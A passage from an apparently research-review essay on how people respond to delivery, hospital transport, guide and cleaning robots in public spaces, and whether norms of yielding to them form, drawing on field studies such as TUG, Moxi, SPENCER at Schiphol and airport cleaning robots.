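People in all these places made room for robots, as they do for bins and puddles. The simplest explanation is that pedestrians walk around a robot to avoid bumping into it, which requires no beliefs about what other people do or think. The leaflet distributor in Seoul said, "That thing only goes straight. People go around." Treating robots as ordinary obstacles would explain why people still gave way after a year, and why they felt free to open the robots' lids.

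It doesn't fit the restaurant worker so well. He pulled in a trolley to let the robot through, which people don't do for a bin, and the cargo driver in Seoul moved his cart for robots that were presumably no danger to him. Both men treated the robot as something that was trying to get somewhere. But they may have acted for their own convenience, since a robot that hits a trolley or stops behind a cart is a nuisance.

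The other reading is that a norm of yielding to robots has begun to form. One of the Cambridge interviewees, Lily, said that on a narrow pavement she would step aside for a robot exactly as she would for a human. If many people feel the same, they are probably extending the courtesy they show other pedestrians to robots. The window cleaner's impatience fits this reading, because a person who is let through is expected to hurry. But courtesy between pedestrians is mutual, and Cheon and Shin describe robots that seldom returned it. For a norm of yielding to those robots to form, people would have to think they should make way without expecting the same in return. Lily didn't go that far. She thought robots shouldn't always have priority, because some people can't easily get out of the way.

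Disapproval of people who don't make way for robots would be useful evidence of a norm. The British, Seoul and Pittsburgh researchers describe no case of one bystander rebuking another for this. The mother in Pittsburgh told her child not to touch the robot because it wasn't theirs, which is a rule about property. Most of Dobrosovestnova's interviewees condemned vandalism against robots, but people also disapprove of kicking a parked bicycle. The lack of rebukes is only weak evidence against a norm, though, because nearly everyone in Seoul moved and there was hardly anyone to rebuke.

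For now, ordinary avoidance explains most encounters between robots and pedestrians, along with some of the courtesy people already show each other on narrow pavements. There is a stronger case that helping stuck robots is becoming a norm in Tallinn, where at least some people publicly blamed others for not helping, although opinion was divided.

To find out whether people yield to a robot because they think it should go first or only to avoid a collision, a researcher would need to watch them where there is no risk of a collision. If a robot has stopped at the edge of a wide pavement, for example, a pedestrian who is only avoiding obstacles will walk past, while one who thinks robots should go first may wait or wave it through, and may be more likely to do so when other people are watching.

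The researcher could then ask passers-by whether most people there make way for the robots, and whether most think one should. If the answers showed that most residents thought robots ought to wait for pedestrians, the researcher could put up a sign saying so in one street and leave a similar street without one. If people with room to spare then made way less often in the street with the sign, their yielding would have depended on what they believed others expected of them, as Bicchieri's definition requires. If nothing changed, and they had read and believed the sign, avoidance or habit would be the better explanation. The robots would have to behave identically in both streets. Otherwise people might change their behaviour because they had learned that the robot would stop, and not because of the sign.

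## Fieldwork with transport robots in hospitals

A hospital porter may meet the same robot several times a shift for years, whereas a pedestrian in Seoul may meet a delivery robot only once. Hospital staff therefore have time to learn what the robot does, how their colleagues respond to it and who gets annoyed when someone blocks it. They could form the expectations in Bicchieri's definition this way, so a norm about robots should appear in hospitals sooner than on streets, if it appears at all.

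Hospitals also have their own order of priority. A team rushing a patient to surgery goes ahead of someone pushing a linen cart, whichever side of the corridor each is on. A bed fills most of an elevator, so a robot already inside can make a patient wait for the next one. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Sup, 2026) reports 53 hours of observation in a large New England teaching hospital, including its emergency department and intensive care units. The research team listed 78 barriers to using robots there, such as unpredictable emergencies, equipment that staff don't put back and technology that runs at a different pace from the work. They concluded that robots currently suit background jobs best, but they saw few robots in use, so the barriers they listed are largely predictions.

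### One robot in two kinds of ward

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied a hospital where the same model of robot, the TUG, delivered to several kinds of unit. Staff in the post-partum units, which look after mothers and newborns, had made it part of their routine, but in the medical units it disrupted the work and staff resisted it.

*How do people react to a robot colleague?* reproduces a later *New Scientist* article that reported what some of the staff had said. One worker on the post-natal ward called the TUG "my buddy" and another called it a delight. A member of the nursing staff on the oncology ward had sworn at it while on the phone and threatened to kick it in the camera if it said "TUG has arrived" one more time, and some staff did kick it.

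Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to the patients, whose needs shaped how each unit worked. Medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot made more work for them than it saved. Heavy traffic and clutter in their corridors also made it break down. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the study, Boinot (2010) explains how the robot's schedule made things worse. The TUG came at fixed times and needed someone to load its linen. Oncology staff often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room, so there might be nobody free when it arrived. On the post-natal ward, a maintenance worker who didn't transport patients was always there to load it.

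The TUG robot made the same announcement, "TUG has arrived", on both wards. This was polite and useful to someone waiting with the linen but rude to someone on the phone about a sick patient. A human porter would have seen the phone and waited, but the TUG could not tell whether it was interrupting.

The robot didn't behave identically in all units, though. The medical units were more cluttered, so the same policy produced more breakdowns there and gave staff more to complain about. Mutlu and Forlizzi also can't separate the effects of workload, clutter and having someone to load the robot, because these varied together.

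The announcement was probably hand-written, but the two wards show how a reward model could go wrong. Suppose 90 percent of post-natal staff prefer a robot that announces itself and 90 percent of oncology staff prefer a silent one. If engineers combine equal numbers of choices from both wards, each option wins half the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives them the same reward even though nearly everyone has a clear preference. If engineers fitted a separate model for each ward, announcing would score 2.2 points higher than silence on the post-natal ward and 2.2 points lower on the oncology ward. They could add the ward as an input, but it would be better for the robot to detect that someone is on the phone.

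According to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2010), the TUG's maker, Aethon, was using the findings to improve the robot's design. Later TUGs still had trouble with right of way. In 2016 a neonatal intensive care nurse described two of them getting stuck near the nurses' station, each waiting for the other to pass. The nurses called this a "Tug of war", but she thought the robots had improved over the previous year.

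### Kitchen staff and porters in a Danish basement

In 2016 a medium-sized Danish hospital installed mobile robots to haul heavy carts of cutlery through its basement, a job that was hard on the kitchen staff. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) describes fieldwork there in May 2020, when the robots were no longer new. The researchers interviewed 26 employees, including 16 kitchen staff, and watched two robots at work.

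The narrow hallways had one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for heavy traffic, such as the porters' trucks, but nobody had assigned the robots to either. At the junctions, the hospital and the robots' developers marked separate robot lanes to show people where the robots would drive. Staff expected the robots to stay in these lanes, but the robots evidently prioritized avoiding obstacles over keeping to the lane, and often drove down the middle of the hallway to get around trucks, people and things left on the floor.

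A robot that came close to a person or an object stopped at once. The staff didn't realise this was a safety measure and found the stops annoying. The problem remained after staff and robots had shared a basement for four years. If an obstacle stayed put, the robot could stand in front of it until its battery ran out. Staff kept leaving boxes and containers in the hallways because they didn't know that this could stop a delivery.

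Eight of the 16 kitchen staff had gone back to doing some of the robots' work. A tablet showed them where a robot was but not what it was doing, so they couldn't tell whether a stationary robot had been blocked by a box, developed a fault or had trouble with a porter. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup conclude that the kitchen staff had become caretakers for machines that were meant to reduce their work.

The porters gained nothing from the robots and often got stuck behind them. Some frustrated workers turned robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup don't say how much of this they saw and how much they heard about in interviews. Porters and kitchen staff met the same robots in the same hallways, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing hospital wards. Clutter and bad driving annoyed both groups, so the porters' greater hostility probably had more to do with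 who benefited. Their trucks may also have made it harder for them to get past the robots.

The kitchen staff in the basement were frustrated with the porters as well as with the robots, and they seem to have thought that others ought to let the robots work. Researchers who followed delivery robots in Britain, Seoul and Pittsburgh had described no bystander rebuking another for failing to make way. But the kitchen staff were complaining about sabotage that made their own jobs harder, and the porters evidently didn't share their view.

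In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, based on fieldwork at three Danish hospitals, Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023) again found unrealistic expectations and extra work for staff. She recommends clearly assigning responsibility for the robots to specific employees, providing dedicated support staff and making sure the building suits the machines. The basement shows why these measures need to go together. Someone has to know that moving a box out of a robot's way is their job, and lane markings help only if the robot follows them. The hospital hadn't run a pilot, which might have exposed both problems.

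### Moxi in Texas

The American Nurses Association worked with Diligent Robotics, the maker of Moxi, to study the robot at three Texas hospitals. Tietze and McBride (2020), in *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice*, report that Moxi worked on one nursing unit at each hospital. It brought admission kits to newly cleaned rooms, collected dirty linen and, in Dallas, carried specimens to the laboratory.

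Hospital staff made many of the adjustments for Moxi, Diligent's delivery robot, before it started work. In Galveston, they needed a hook on each patient's door where the robot could hang clean linen, and in Houston, someone built boxes that its arm could open. In Dallas, charge nurses, who organise the work of each shift, created two forms listing what every patient needed, and Diligent's engineers used them to program the robot's deliveries.

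The results were mostly encouraging. In Houston, Moxi checked the fall-risk signs outside patients' rooms. The hospital reported that every sign matched the patient's electronic record within 45 minutes of a change. Daily deliveries also rose over the four-week pilot.

The staff comments are harder to interpret because the reported percentages are shares of themes, not of comments. Tietze and McBride sorted 119 comments into 33 themes and give "positive impact" a frequency of 21.2 percent, or seven of the 33 themes. In all, 15 themes were positive, 16 were neutral or negative and two were mixed. These figures don't show how many people liked working with Moxi. Two of the less favourable themes concerned physical space, including how to avoid bumping into the robot.

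The hospitals were also unusually receptive. The organisers chose them partly for their innovative culture, and some staff were proud that their unit was chosen. Engineers turned nurses' forms into instructions for the robot, so the pilot tested Moxi together with a support team that an ordinary ward might not have.

### Why MultiCare gave up its 14 robots

MultiCare, a hospital system in Washington State, introduced Moxi in 2023 and had as many as 14 of the robots in five hospitals. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* gives the fullest account of what went wrong, based on interviews with nurses at two of the hospitals.

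Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital, said Moxi got lost in corridors, called for help with elevator buttons and went back and forth in front of the elevator doors. Eventually it needed a human handler. She and her colleagues didn't trust it to deliver blood samples while they were still usable. The hospital already had pneumatic tubes for sending small items between floors.

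A nurse at Tacoma General recalled that Moxi had followed a colleague into an elevator and wedged her into a corner. The colleague had to ride to the robot's floor, wait for it to leave and then go back down. This is a second-hand account of one ride, but keeping a comfortable passing distance wouldn't have prevented the problem. People in an elevator are always close together and let one another out, so the robot needed to leave her a path to the door.

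*Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot* (Nodell, 2026), a mock obituary from the nurses' union, says the robots were annoying, often got in the way, and never saved much time because they needed an escort between floors. Nurses also dressed Moxi in a wig, and one at Good Samaritan told Proof News that they had used it most often to send candy to other floors.

Good Samaritan stopped using Moxi in July 2024, and Tacoma General stopped in August 2025. Management told Tacoma General staff by email that "utilization of the robots was not extensive". MultiCare's spokesman, Scott Thompson, said the cost didn't match the use, according to Nurse.org's *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. The low use fits the nurses' account, since a robot that nobody trusts with blood samples will make few deliveries. But management didn't say why use was low, and unreliability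 may not have been the only reason.

Good Samaritan's nurses were negotiating a contract when Moxi arrived, and they wanted more staff so they could take breaks. Ruth Gelbach, one of the nurses, took the spending on robots as a sign that the hospital didn't think nurses were worth the money. The union had told the Tacoma News Tribune, in *Tacoma General's newest employee works 22 hours a day*, that it didn't oppose Moxi in principle but wanted nurses involved in the decision. Some nurses may have avoided the robot partly because nobody had consulted them.

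Tacoma General also had pneumatic tubes, but MultiCare's Deaconess Hospital in Spokane did not, as Seattle Met (2023) noted. MultiCare said Moxi had saved nurses at Deaconess 4.92 million steps in its first few months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MultiCare rolls out nursing aid robots to 2 hospitals*. If the hospital got this figure by converting the robots' mileage into steps, it would include trips on which someone walked alongside. Even so, Moxi was probably more useful to a hospital without tubes. Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, argues that tubes carry small items between fixed points, while Moxi can carry bulkier loads and make several stops.

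Thomaz also more or less conceded that elevators were a problem, telling Proof News that MultiCare had helped the company "refine elevator integration". The company had boasted of 100,000 autonomous elevator rides in 2024, but that total doesn't show how many attempts failed or how many passengers had to make room. Most of the nurses' complaints were about navigation and reliability, and none shows that Moxi had learned a bad norm from data.

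### Deployments that went better

CBS News reported that Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles was still using three Moxis two years after introducing them. David Marshall, the hospital's chief nursing executive, described positive reactions from patients, staff and visitors, and said one patient had asked for Moxi to visit her after surgery. He is apparently the David Marshall who took part in the Galveston pilot, so he already knew the robot well and may have advocated for it.

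Serve's seven extended hospital contracts are stronger evidence, because those hospitals chose to keep paying. Proof News asked 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi whether they still used it. Five said yes and the others didn't reply, so the number could be from five to 14. Proof News also cites a researcher who found 19 Reddit users with direct experience of Moxi, all of whom viewed it negatively, but people with complaints are more likely to post.

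A robot can appeal to cancer care staff if it takes over one of their chores. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) describes a medical assistant at an Indiana cancer centre who used to make 10 to 15 trips a day carrying specimens. The oncology staff who disliked the TUG had to interrupt their work to load it, so it could add to their work.

In a project that began in 2019, Toyota sent developers to watch nurses around the clock for two weeks at Toyota Memorial Hospital, which it owns in Japan. Some nurses resented outsiders asking whether their tasks added any value, according to Toyota Times' *The Mystery Box Bringing Toyota's Kaizen into Hospitals* (2022). The developers found that nurses in the emergency ward, which had no direct elevator to the pharmacy, spent 40 percent of their time fetching things. Relations improved as the developers came to appreciate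 how hard the work was, and by 2022 the hospital had four robots carrying equipment and samples. This account comes from Toyota itself and includes no measure of how much time the robots saved.

In a pilot in two Moscow hospitals, six robots made 4,590 deliveries in three months and saved staff almost 3,000 hours, according to officials' figures in Агентство «Москва»'s *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026). That is 39 minutes saved per delivery. The robots drove about 445 metres per delivery, which a person can walk in five or six minutes. Waiting for elevators and walking back would add time, but the claimed saving still looks too high. The officials also say a survey found staff satisfied with the robots.

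### Seven months on a German ward

Warmbein and Sehn (2025) studied the introduction of the robot JEEVES, originally a moving minibar for hotels, on a nuclear medicine ward in Munich. Patients used a phone app to order water, towels, cool packs or toothbrushes, and the robot brought them. The researchers began with a month of ordinary work, then added the app in the second month and the robot in the third. At regular intervals, they followed nurses through their shifts, recording every walk, and asked staff how stressed they were.

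The study concludes that this first use of the technology "worked well", but it found no direct effect on stress or walking distances. Walks of under ten metres made up 62 percent of the total before the change and up to 71 percent later. The only statistically significant difference was between the month with the app alone and the last month of supported robot use. Median stress on a 20-point scale was 3 at the start and 2.5 at the end, fluctuating in between. Nurses' radiation exposure didn't change either, probably because they already kept contact with treated patients to a minimum.

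JEEVES may have had too little to do. Patients made 657 requests through the app in six months. Three quarters were for service items, and staff still handled some of those, so the robot made at most about three deliveries a day. The nurses the researchers followed made roughly 60 walks per shift, so even a perfectly reliable robot would barely have changed the total.

The ward was also an easy place for a robot to work. Patients were stable and stayed isolated in their rooms for 48 hours after treatment, visitors were few, and emergency transports were rare. The robot used only one corridor because fire doors blocked the way to the other. Until the final month, the manufacturer's operators supervised it whenever it was running. The study shows that a transport robot can work on a quiet ward for months without obviously disrupting the staff's routine, but this robot never had to compete for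 space with a porter in a hurry.

### Thirty care workers in a simulated ward

Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested a robot in a laboratory furnished as a small ward. *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* (Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert, 2026) reports the reactions of 30 people, mostly nurses and nursing assistants. Pairs of participants took turns playing nurse and patient in sessions of about 90 minutes, while the robot delivered messages, small items and drinks according to a script.

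Participants rated the robot favorably, with a median of 20 out of 21 for usability and 21 out of 28 for usefulness. Their median rating for how much they would want to use it was 224.5 out of 300. Skepticism was low, at 10.5 on a scale from 4 to 28.

The robot drove at no more than 1.4 kilometres an hour. This limit was a fixed setting rather than a learned norm, but Friese and colleagues say it agrees with their project's earlier finding that caregivers consider a slow approach more comfortable and safer. At that speed the robot needs more than two minutes to cover a 50-metre corridor, compared with about 36 seconds for someone walking normally, so people who prefer a slow approach may still dislike being stuck behind it.

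When the Berlin robot met an obstacle, it slowed down, tried to go around and, if it couldn't, stopped and waited. The robots in the Danish basement did much the same, and some porters responded by locking them up. None of the Berlin participants had to get a truck past the robot, and no real patient was waiting while they loaded the drinks. The participants had also volunteered for the study, and the researchers had trained them to use the robot.

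The contrast shows that high ratings after a short trial are weak evidence that staff will keep using a robot. It does not prove that the Berlin robot would fail in a hospital, because the machine, tasks, staff and building were all different from those in Denmark or at MultiCare. The difference isn't simply between laboratory and hospital, since the Texas pilot got a fairly warm reception on real wards. Having the developers nearby may have helped in Texas and Munich, but it can't be enough, since Diligent says it also kept engineers at MultiCare's hospitals for an extended period. A better test would put the Berlin robot on a working ward and give the same people the same questionnaire after six months.

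### Which adaptations last

The best evidence of lasting adaptation comes from the Danish basement, where half the kitchen staff were doing robots' jobs themselves four years after the machines arrived. They had learned that deliveries might not turn up, and as long as this was true they had good reason not to rely on the robots. Neither this habit nor the porters' sabotage can have been a reaction to the robots being new. But the researchers visited only once, so they can't say whether either behavior was growing or fading.

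Affection for the robots may be less durable. Ljungblad and colleagues, whose research Tornbjerg and Kanstrup cite, found that hospital staff could see a robot as an alien, a machine, a worker or a work partner, and that their view could change as they worked with it more closely. At a Norwegian hospital with 21 transport robots, people gave the machines personalities, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels*. MultiCare's programme failed despite the wig and the candy deliveries, and by August 2025 the nurses who spoke to Proof News had almost completely abandoned Moxi. This looks like a novelty effect, although a more reliable robot might have kept their interest.

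New routines and equipment probably last only while someone maintains them. The charge nurses in Dallas were using their forms every day by the end of the pilot, but Moxi's engineers were waiting for the information. A hook on a door is an exception because it needs no upkeep, but a form takes a few minutes of every shift and is worth filling in only if the supplies arrive.

Nurses can also stop sending for the robot, which pedestrians can't do. Staff then no longer accommodate it and have fewer awkward encounters with it, but only because it is parked. An operator who looked only at conflicts per week could mistake this for progress. Disuse could also distort the training data. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said in March 2026 that buying Diligent would help the company collect indoor navigation data to improve its models. Hospitals that have given up on Moxi will contribute none,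 so future robots will learn mainly from buildings where staff tolerated it.

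## Guide and cleaning robots in museums, malls, stations and airports

Nurses who lose patience with a transport robot can stop requesting it, but people following a guide robot can leave halfway, so the robot has to keep them with it while it gets past everyone else. A pace that suits an empty corridor may be too fast for someone pulling a suitcase, and a gap wide enough for the robot may close before the last child in a group gets through.

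### Museum tours

RHINO gave tours at a museum in Bonn in 1997, and Minerva at one in Washington, D.C., in 1998. According to Mavrogiannis and colleagues, the two robots served thousands of tour requests over several weeks among unscripted visitors. Both treated visitors as obstacles that would not react. This was a practical way to avoid collisions, but robots built this way tend to block people's paths and get into what researchers call the reciprocal dance, in which a robot and a person surprise each other and briefly dodge back and forth. Neither robot had a model of how people walk, so the tours are not evidence about learned norms.

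Later researchers looked more closely at the people following the robot. *How can a tour guide robot's orientation influence* describes a remote-controlled guide in the Royal Alcázar, a palace in Seville, where visitors reacted strongly to the direction the robot faced. Earlier research had found that lone visitors and pairs join robot tours, so the people following at the end may not be the ones who started. Mavrogiannis and colleagues review work by Nanavati and colleagues, who modeled how people follow a robot and had their robot use the model to choose movements that would lead followers to their destination.

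### SPENCER at Schiphol

The Dutch airline KLM wanted fewer passengers to get lost and miss their connections at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. About 70 percent of its passengers change planes there, according to the University of Twente's *Robot Spencer accompanies first passengers at Schiphol airport*. SPENCER, a three-year research project that began in 2013 with a budget of 4.3 million euros, built a person-sized robot to lead passengers from their arrival gate to passport control. The robot had a head that turned, a touchscreen and a boarding-pass reader.

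Learning social rules was one of the project's stated aims. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists "normative human behavior learning and modeling" among them. Triebel, Arras and colleagues, in *SPENCER*, written before the airport tests, describe where the robot's rules came from:

| Conduct | Source |
|---|---|
| How to approach one person | 11 demonstrations by an expert |
| Not cutting between people who are together | Costs learned in a simulated crowd |
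| Keeping out of the main flow of people | Recorded directions and speeds of movement |
| How far to stay from a group | Online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina |
| Not passing in front of people reading flight monitors | Two days of video at Schiphol, which researchers interpreted |
| Stopping when a follower drops out | Engineers' design |

The approach, the crowd costs and the map of movement are learned norms. People wrote the other rules by hand, after studying travellers or making a design decision.

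The learned parts used fairly little data about real encounters. The engineers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples, to derive the robot's way of approaching people from the expert's 11 demonstrations. These showed how the expert thought a robot should approach someone, but didn't record how that person felt about it. Pedestrians in the simulated crowd followed models from social science, so the costs may partly reproduce those models' assumptions.

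The rule about monitors came from watching passengers at Schiphol, who stood back from the flight information screens to read them and left a strip of empty floor in front. A robot that had learned only to keep its distance from people would tend to drive along that strip, blocking everyone's view. A policy that imitated recorded walkers might avoid the strip, but only if the recordings included enough people walking around it.

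The robot handled groups poorly, although its job was to lead them. Its software checked whether someone was still following, but the engineers had tested this with only one person at a time. The robot counted a whole group as following as long as one person was. If a father stopped at the toilets with two children while the mother kept walking, the robot would continue to passport control with her.

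Triebel and colleagues hoped to solve this by identifying a spokesperson, such as a parent or teacher, whom the rest of the group would follow. But airports are too noisy for a robot to pick out speech reliably, and gestures were a poor substitute because up to half of speech in the recordings they examined came without strong gesturing. The robot therefore relied on people's height and where they stood. This would rule out small children, but the robot could mistake a tall teenager for the spokesperson.

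### What the airport tests covered

According to the travel news site GTP (2015), the first test at Schiphol began on 30 November 2015, lasted a week and involved no passengers. Örebro University's *Robot to help passengers find their way at airport* named glass and parked luggage trolleys as difficulties. Trolleys left against a wall hide it from the robot's sensors, so the robot can misjudge how far away the wall is.

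At the end of March 2016, the SPENCER robot guided real passengers. CNRS News' *Navigating the Crowd with SPENCER* (2016) describes how the robot matched its speed to theirs and sped up slightly when they were late, to encourage them to hurry. It turned its head before changing direction, much as a driver uses an indicator. It also turned its head towards people coming the other way. Its cameras could detect them without this movement, but the engineers wanted people to know that the robot had detected them.

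*A guide robot at the airport* (2017), an early report on the field trial, says that the robot guided nine groups of passengers. Even nine perfect trips would not rule out a high failure rate, because a robot that fails with one group in four would still succeed with nine in a row about one time in 13. According to Örebro University's *Spencer*, Kai Arras, who managed the project, called it a tremendous success and said that the robot had operated "safely and without disruption". Achim Lilienthal, a professor at the university, mentioned that crowds sometimes blocked the robot's path. The university gives no figures for how often crowds did so or how many followers dropped out.

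It is also unclear how much of the robot's behaviour during these trips was learned. Triebel and colleagues described the assembled robot as combining the maps, the laser tracking and the planning software, but did not list the learned approach among its working parts. Mohamed Chetouani, one of the researchers, later told CNRS News that the team had used motion capture to teach the robot to approach groups, a task he considered "too complex to be written as rules". But approaching a group takes only a few seconds of a trip that could be hundreds of metres long. For most of the way, the robot had to keep pace with its followers and avoid other people, and well-designed hand-written rules might have done this just as well.

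KLM said after the test that the partners would evaluate the results and discuss the next phase. *Investigating positioning and gaze behaviors of social robots*, a 2017 doctoral thesis, drew on nine laboratory and field studies and concluded that guide robots should behave in a human-like way "to an extent". It also recommended that researchers study people's reactions during development, in the places where the robot will work. At Schiphol, passengers met the robot only in the last weeks of a three-year project.

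### Children in a Japanese shopping mall

Most rules for how robots pass people assume that the people want to get past too. Engineers in Japan gave a robot a social force model designed for places like shopping malls, and pedestrians found it comfortable in two-hour field trials. But keeping a comfortable distance doesn't help when a child deliberately steps in front of the robot.

Children in a mall hallway repeatedly blocked a robot's path, insulted it, and sometimes kicked and punched it. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* covers two studies of the problem. For *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues built a statistical model that estimated the risk of abuse from how long people had been interacting with the robot, how many pedestrians were around, and whether the people nearby were taller or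 shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk rose, the robot moved towards a busier area or a taller person, so that an adult might step in.

Children abused the robot less often when it used the model. This is one of the few public trials in which outsiders know which part of a robot's behaviour came from data. The robot learned to predict abuse, but engineers decided that it should respond by escaping. The model did not represent how a robot ought to treat children, so its success is stronger evidence that a robot can predict abuse than that it can follow a social norm.

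A robot that leaves its route to escape abuse is not doing its job, and a delivery robot on a sidewalk may have no crowd or parent to move towards. Many adults in wheelchairs are less than 1.4 metres tall when seated, so the height rule could classify them as children and make the robot more likely to move away. Moving towards a tall person is not always safe either. Nishiwaki and colleagues (2024) note that abuse came mostly from children in some studies, but that other researchers have reported it from adults too.

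For the companion study, researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot. Most had been curious about how it would react or had enjoyed abusing it, and they saw it as human-like. About half thought it could perceive what they were doing, so making a robot seem more human may not protect it. Children may also find it entertaining when the robot runs away, and those who met it every week might learn to chase it.

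### Leading a blind person

A blind person following a guide robot may be unable to see why it has stopped or what is in the way. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) cites research by Brian Due (2023), who compared a guide dog with Spot, a four-legged robot, as it led a visually impaired person around pedestrians. Due describes the person and the robot as moving as a unit. The sociologist Erving Goffman called people who are visibly out together a "with", as opposed to a "single" walking alone.

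For safety, other pedestrians need to recognise that the robot and the person following it are together. Most people know what a guide dog's harness means and leave room for both dog and owner. A robot has no equally familiar sign, and some people may watch it and overlook the person behind it. A policy that left room only for the robot's own body could likewise steer it into a gap too narrow for the pair. Counts of completed trips and collisions would not show how much room a crowd had left them, so a field trial would need to record the space on both sides of the follower as well as the robot's path.

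### Two cleaning robots at a European airport

For their own study, Brown and colleagues filmed two floor-cleaning robots, one chest-high and the other hip-high, during normal daytime work at a major European airport. Their six hours of video cover three public areas and trips on which cleaners drove the machines by hand. They chose 40 episodes, lasting from ten seconds to three minutes, in which something had gone wrong, gone unusually smoothly, or seemed especially typical or odd. They then transcribed 22 shorter clips movement by movement.

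These recordings show how a robot needs to behave in a particular place, but not how well a learned policy would do so. Brown and colleagues did not examine the robots' software, and they note that the robots were clearly not built for social interaction. They chose the 40 clips for what each revealed, so the clips don't show how often problems occurred. The researchers stress that the robots mostly avoided collisions and that delays were short. They walked beside the robots with visible cameras, which may have drawn more attention to the robots than usual.

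In one episode, the smaller robot was sweeping around a closed gate without bothering anyone. A plane arrived, passengers streamed out, and the robot drove into the gate area and got stuck behind a luggage trolley. The passengers had to walk around it until a cleaning supervisor took control and drove it away.

People were using the floor differently, although it had barely changed, so a policy trained on recordings of quiet gates would have faced a distribution shift. A hand-written rule may be a better remedy than learning. Arrival times are roughly known in advance, so the rule could send the robot away ten minutes before each plane arrives. The cleaners already did something similar by preferring to run the robots at night, when the gates were less busy.

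### The halting problem

A timetable would not have helped in one encounter in the middle of a hall. A mother and child were walking near a couple they didn't know when a robot stopped directly in front of all four. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of the way before they arrived. They all stopped, and after a few seconds the couple went around the robot on one side and the mother and child on the other. Just then the robot started moving again, into the mother and child's path. The mother pulled the child past it almost at a run, and the robot turned slightly towards them as they went.

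The four pedestrians couldn't tell whether the robot was yielding or stuck. This is an example of the halting problem, which Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen described in 2023 using videos of self-driving cars. Some cars appeared to wait for another driver, then moved off just as that driver did, leaving both briefly stuck.

People usually avoid such stand-offs by continuously adjusting to one another. When the mother stepped to one side, she made way for the robot and also showed where she was about to walk. Another pedestrian would have left that side free. The robot did the opposite, possibly because its software only checked whether the floor ahead was clear. If so, the pedestrians caused the second conflict by stepping aside, which cleared the floor and started the robot moving.

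The freezing robot problem can make a robot stop, but people would have trouble interpreting a stopped robot even if every stop were justified. A robot that stops to let someone pass can cause the same stand-off as one that stops because of a faulty sensor.

Stopping can also look better in the data than it feels to the people nearby. In a hypothetical example, pedestrians are four metres from a point that a robot will clear in two seconds. At an ordinary walking pace, they will reach that point about 0.9 seconds after the robot leaves it. Gehrke and colleagues would have classed the encounter as dangerous because this gap, called the post-encroachment time, is below 1.5 seconds, even though nobody would have needed to change pace. If engineers penalised such short gaps in training, the robot could learn to stop when continuing would be clearer and easier for everyone.

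A visible signal might help. SPENCER's head showed which way the robot was about to turn and whom it had detected, and engineers could give a cleaning robot a light that means "go ahead". The signal would have to match what the robot did next, because a light that came on just before the robot set off in front of the mother and child would be worse than no light.

### Queues, luggage and doorways

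At an airport café, three people were waiting in line when the larger robot, with a camera on top, turned towards a small gap between the first and second. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him moved back. The robot stopped and wiggled from side to side. The second person then moved again to widen the gap, but the robot stayed where it was. Its steering wheel spun all the way right, then all the way left. Finally, it drove around the queue on the other side, where the third person had to get out of its way.

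Making room did not help because the robot didn't respond to it. The gap also led only to the café counter, as was clear from how the people were standing. SPENCER's software might have handled this better. It grouped people by their distance, direction and relative speed, and its learned penalties discouraged routes between members of a group. It would probably have treated three people standing still, close together and facing the counter as one group. But a system that relies on these cues could also miss a queue with wide gaps, or mistake two strangers who stopped side by side for companions.

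Queueing is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. People join at the back because they expect others to do so and expect complaints if they don't. The travellers at the café stared at the robot and were amused by it, but they might have spoken sharply to a person who pushed through the line. They may not have thought the norm applied to a machine. Or they may have seen that the robot wasn't trying to buy coffee, so it had disrupted the line without breaking the rule about whose turn it was.

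Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues built a robot to manage queues, modelled it on human guards and tested it at a public event. In *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot*, they warn that it is difficult to get people to accept instructions or admonishments from a robot. A cleaning robot only needs to recognise a queue and keep out of it, so the people in line don't have to take instructions from it.

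The people waiting outside the airport toilets were harder to interpret. Eight people were standing around or going in while the robot drove back and forth about a metre from the doors. One man was guarding luggage on the floor until his companion came out. The robot then headed for the space between the couple and their bags, and they had to grab the bags and step back. Soon afterwards it stopped in front of the toilet door.

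A robot that measures only free space treats a gap between a person and a suitcase like any other gap. People see that the suitcase belongs to someone who wouldn't want to be separated from it. SPENCER's grouping software would not necessarily have stopped the robot from driving through the gap, because it linked people with one another and not with their belongings. Triebel and colleagues were developing software to recognise carts and trolleys, but mainly because these could endanger the robot.

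### Three missing abilities

Brown and colleagues conclude from these episodes that the robots could not adjust to people who were adjusting to them, recognise which people were together, or understand what a place was for.

Planners that predict how people will react to the robot already handle part of the adjustment. But even when the prediction is correct, people also need to be able to tell what the robot will do. Brown and colleagues give the example of a robot waiting for an elevator. It should position itself so that people can see it is waiting, rather than just stop nearby.

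Sociologists cited by Brown and colleagues found that pedestrians avoid walking through a group, and that people can still see a parent and child as together when they are some way apart. A robot that identified groups by distance alone might drive between the two. Brown and colleagues suggest that robots should distinguish kinds of people as well as groups, because some norms about giving way depend on who someone is. A robot would then have to guess strangers' roles from their appearance, and it could make more mistakes about people whose appearance is unusual for the software.

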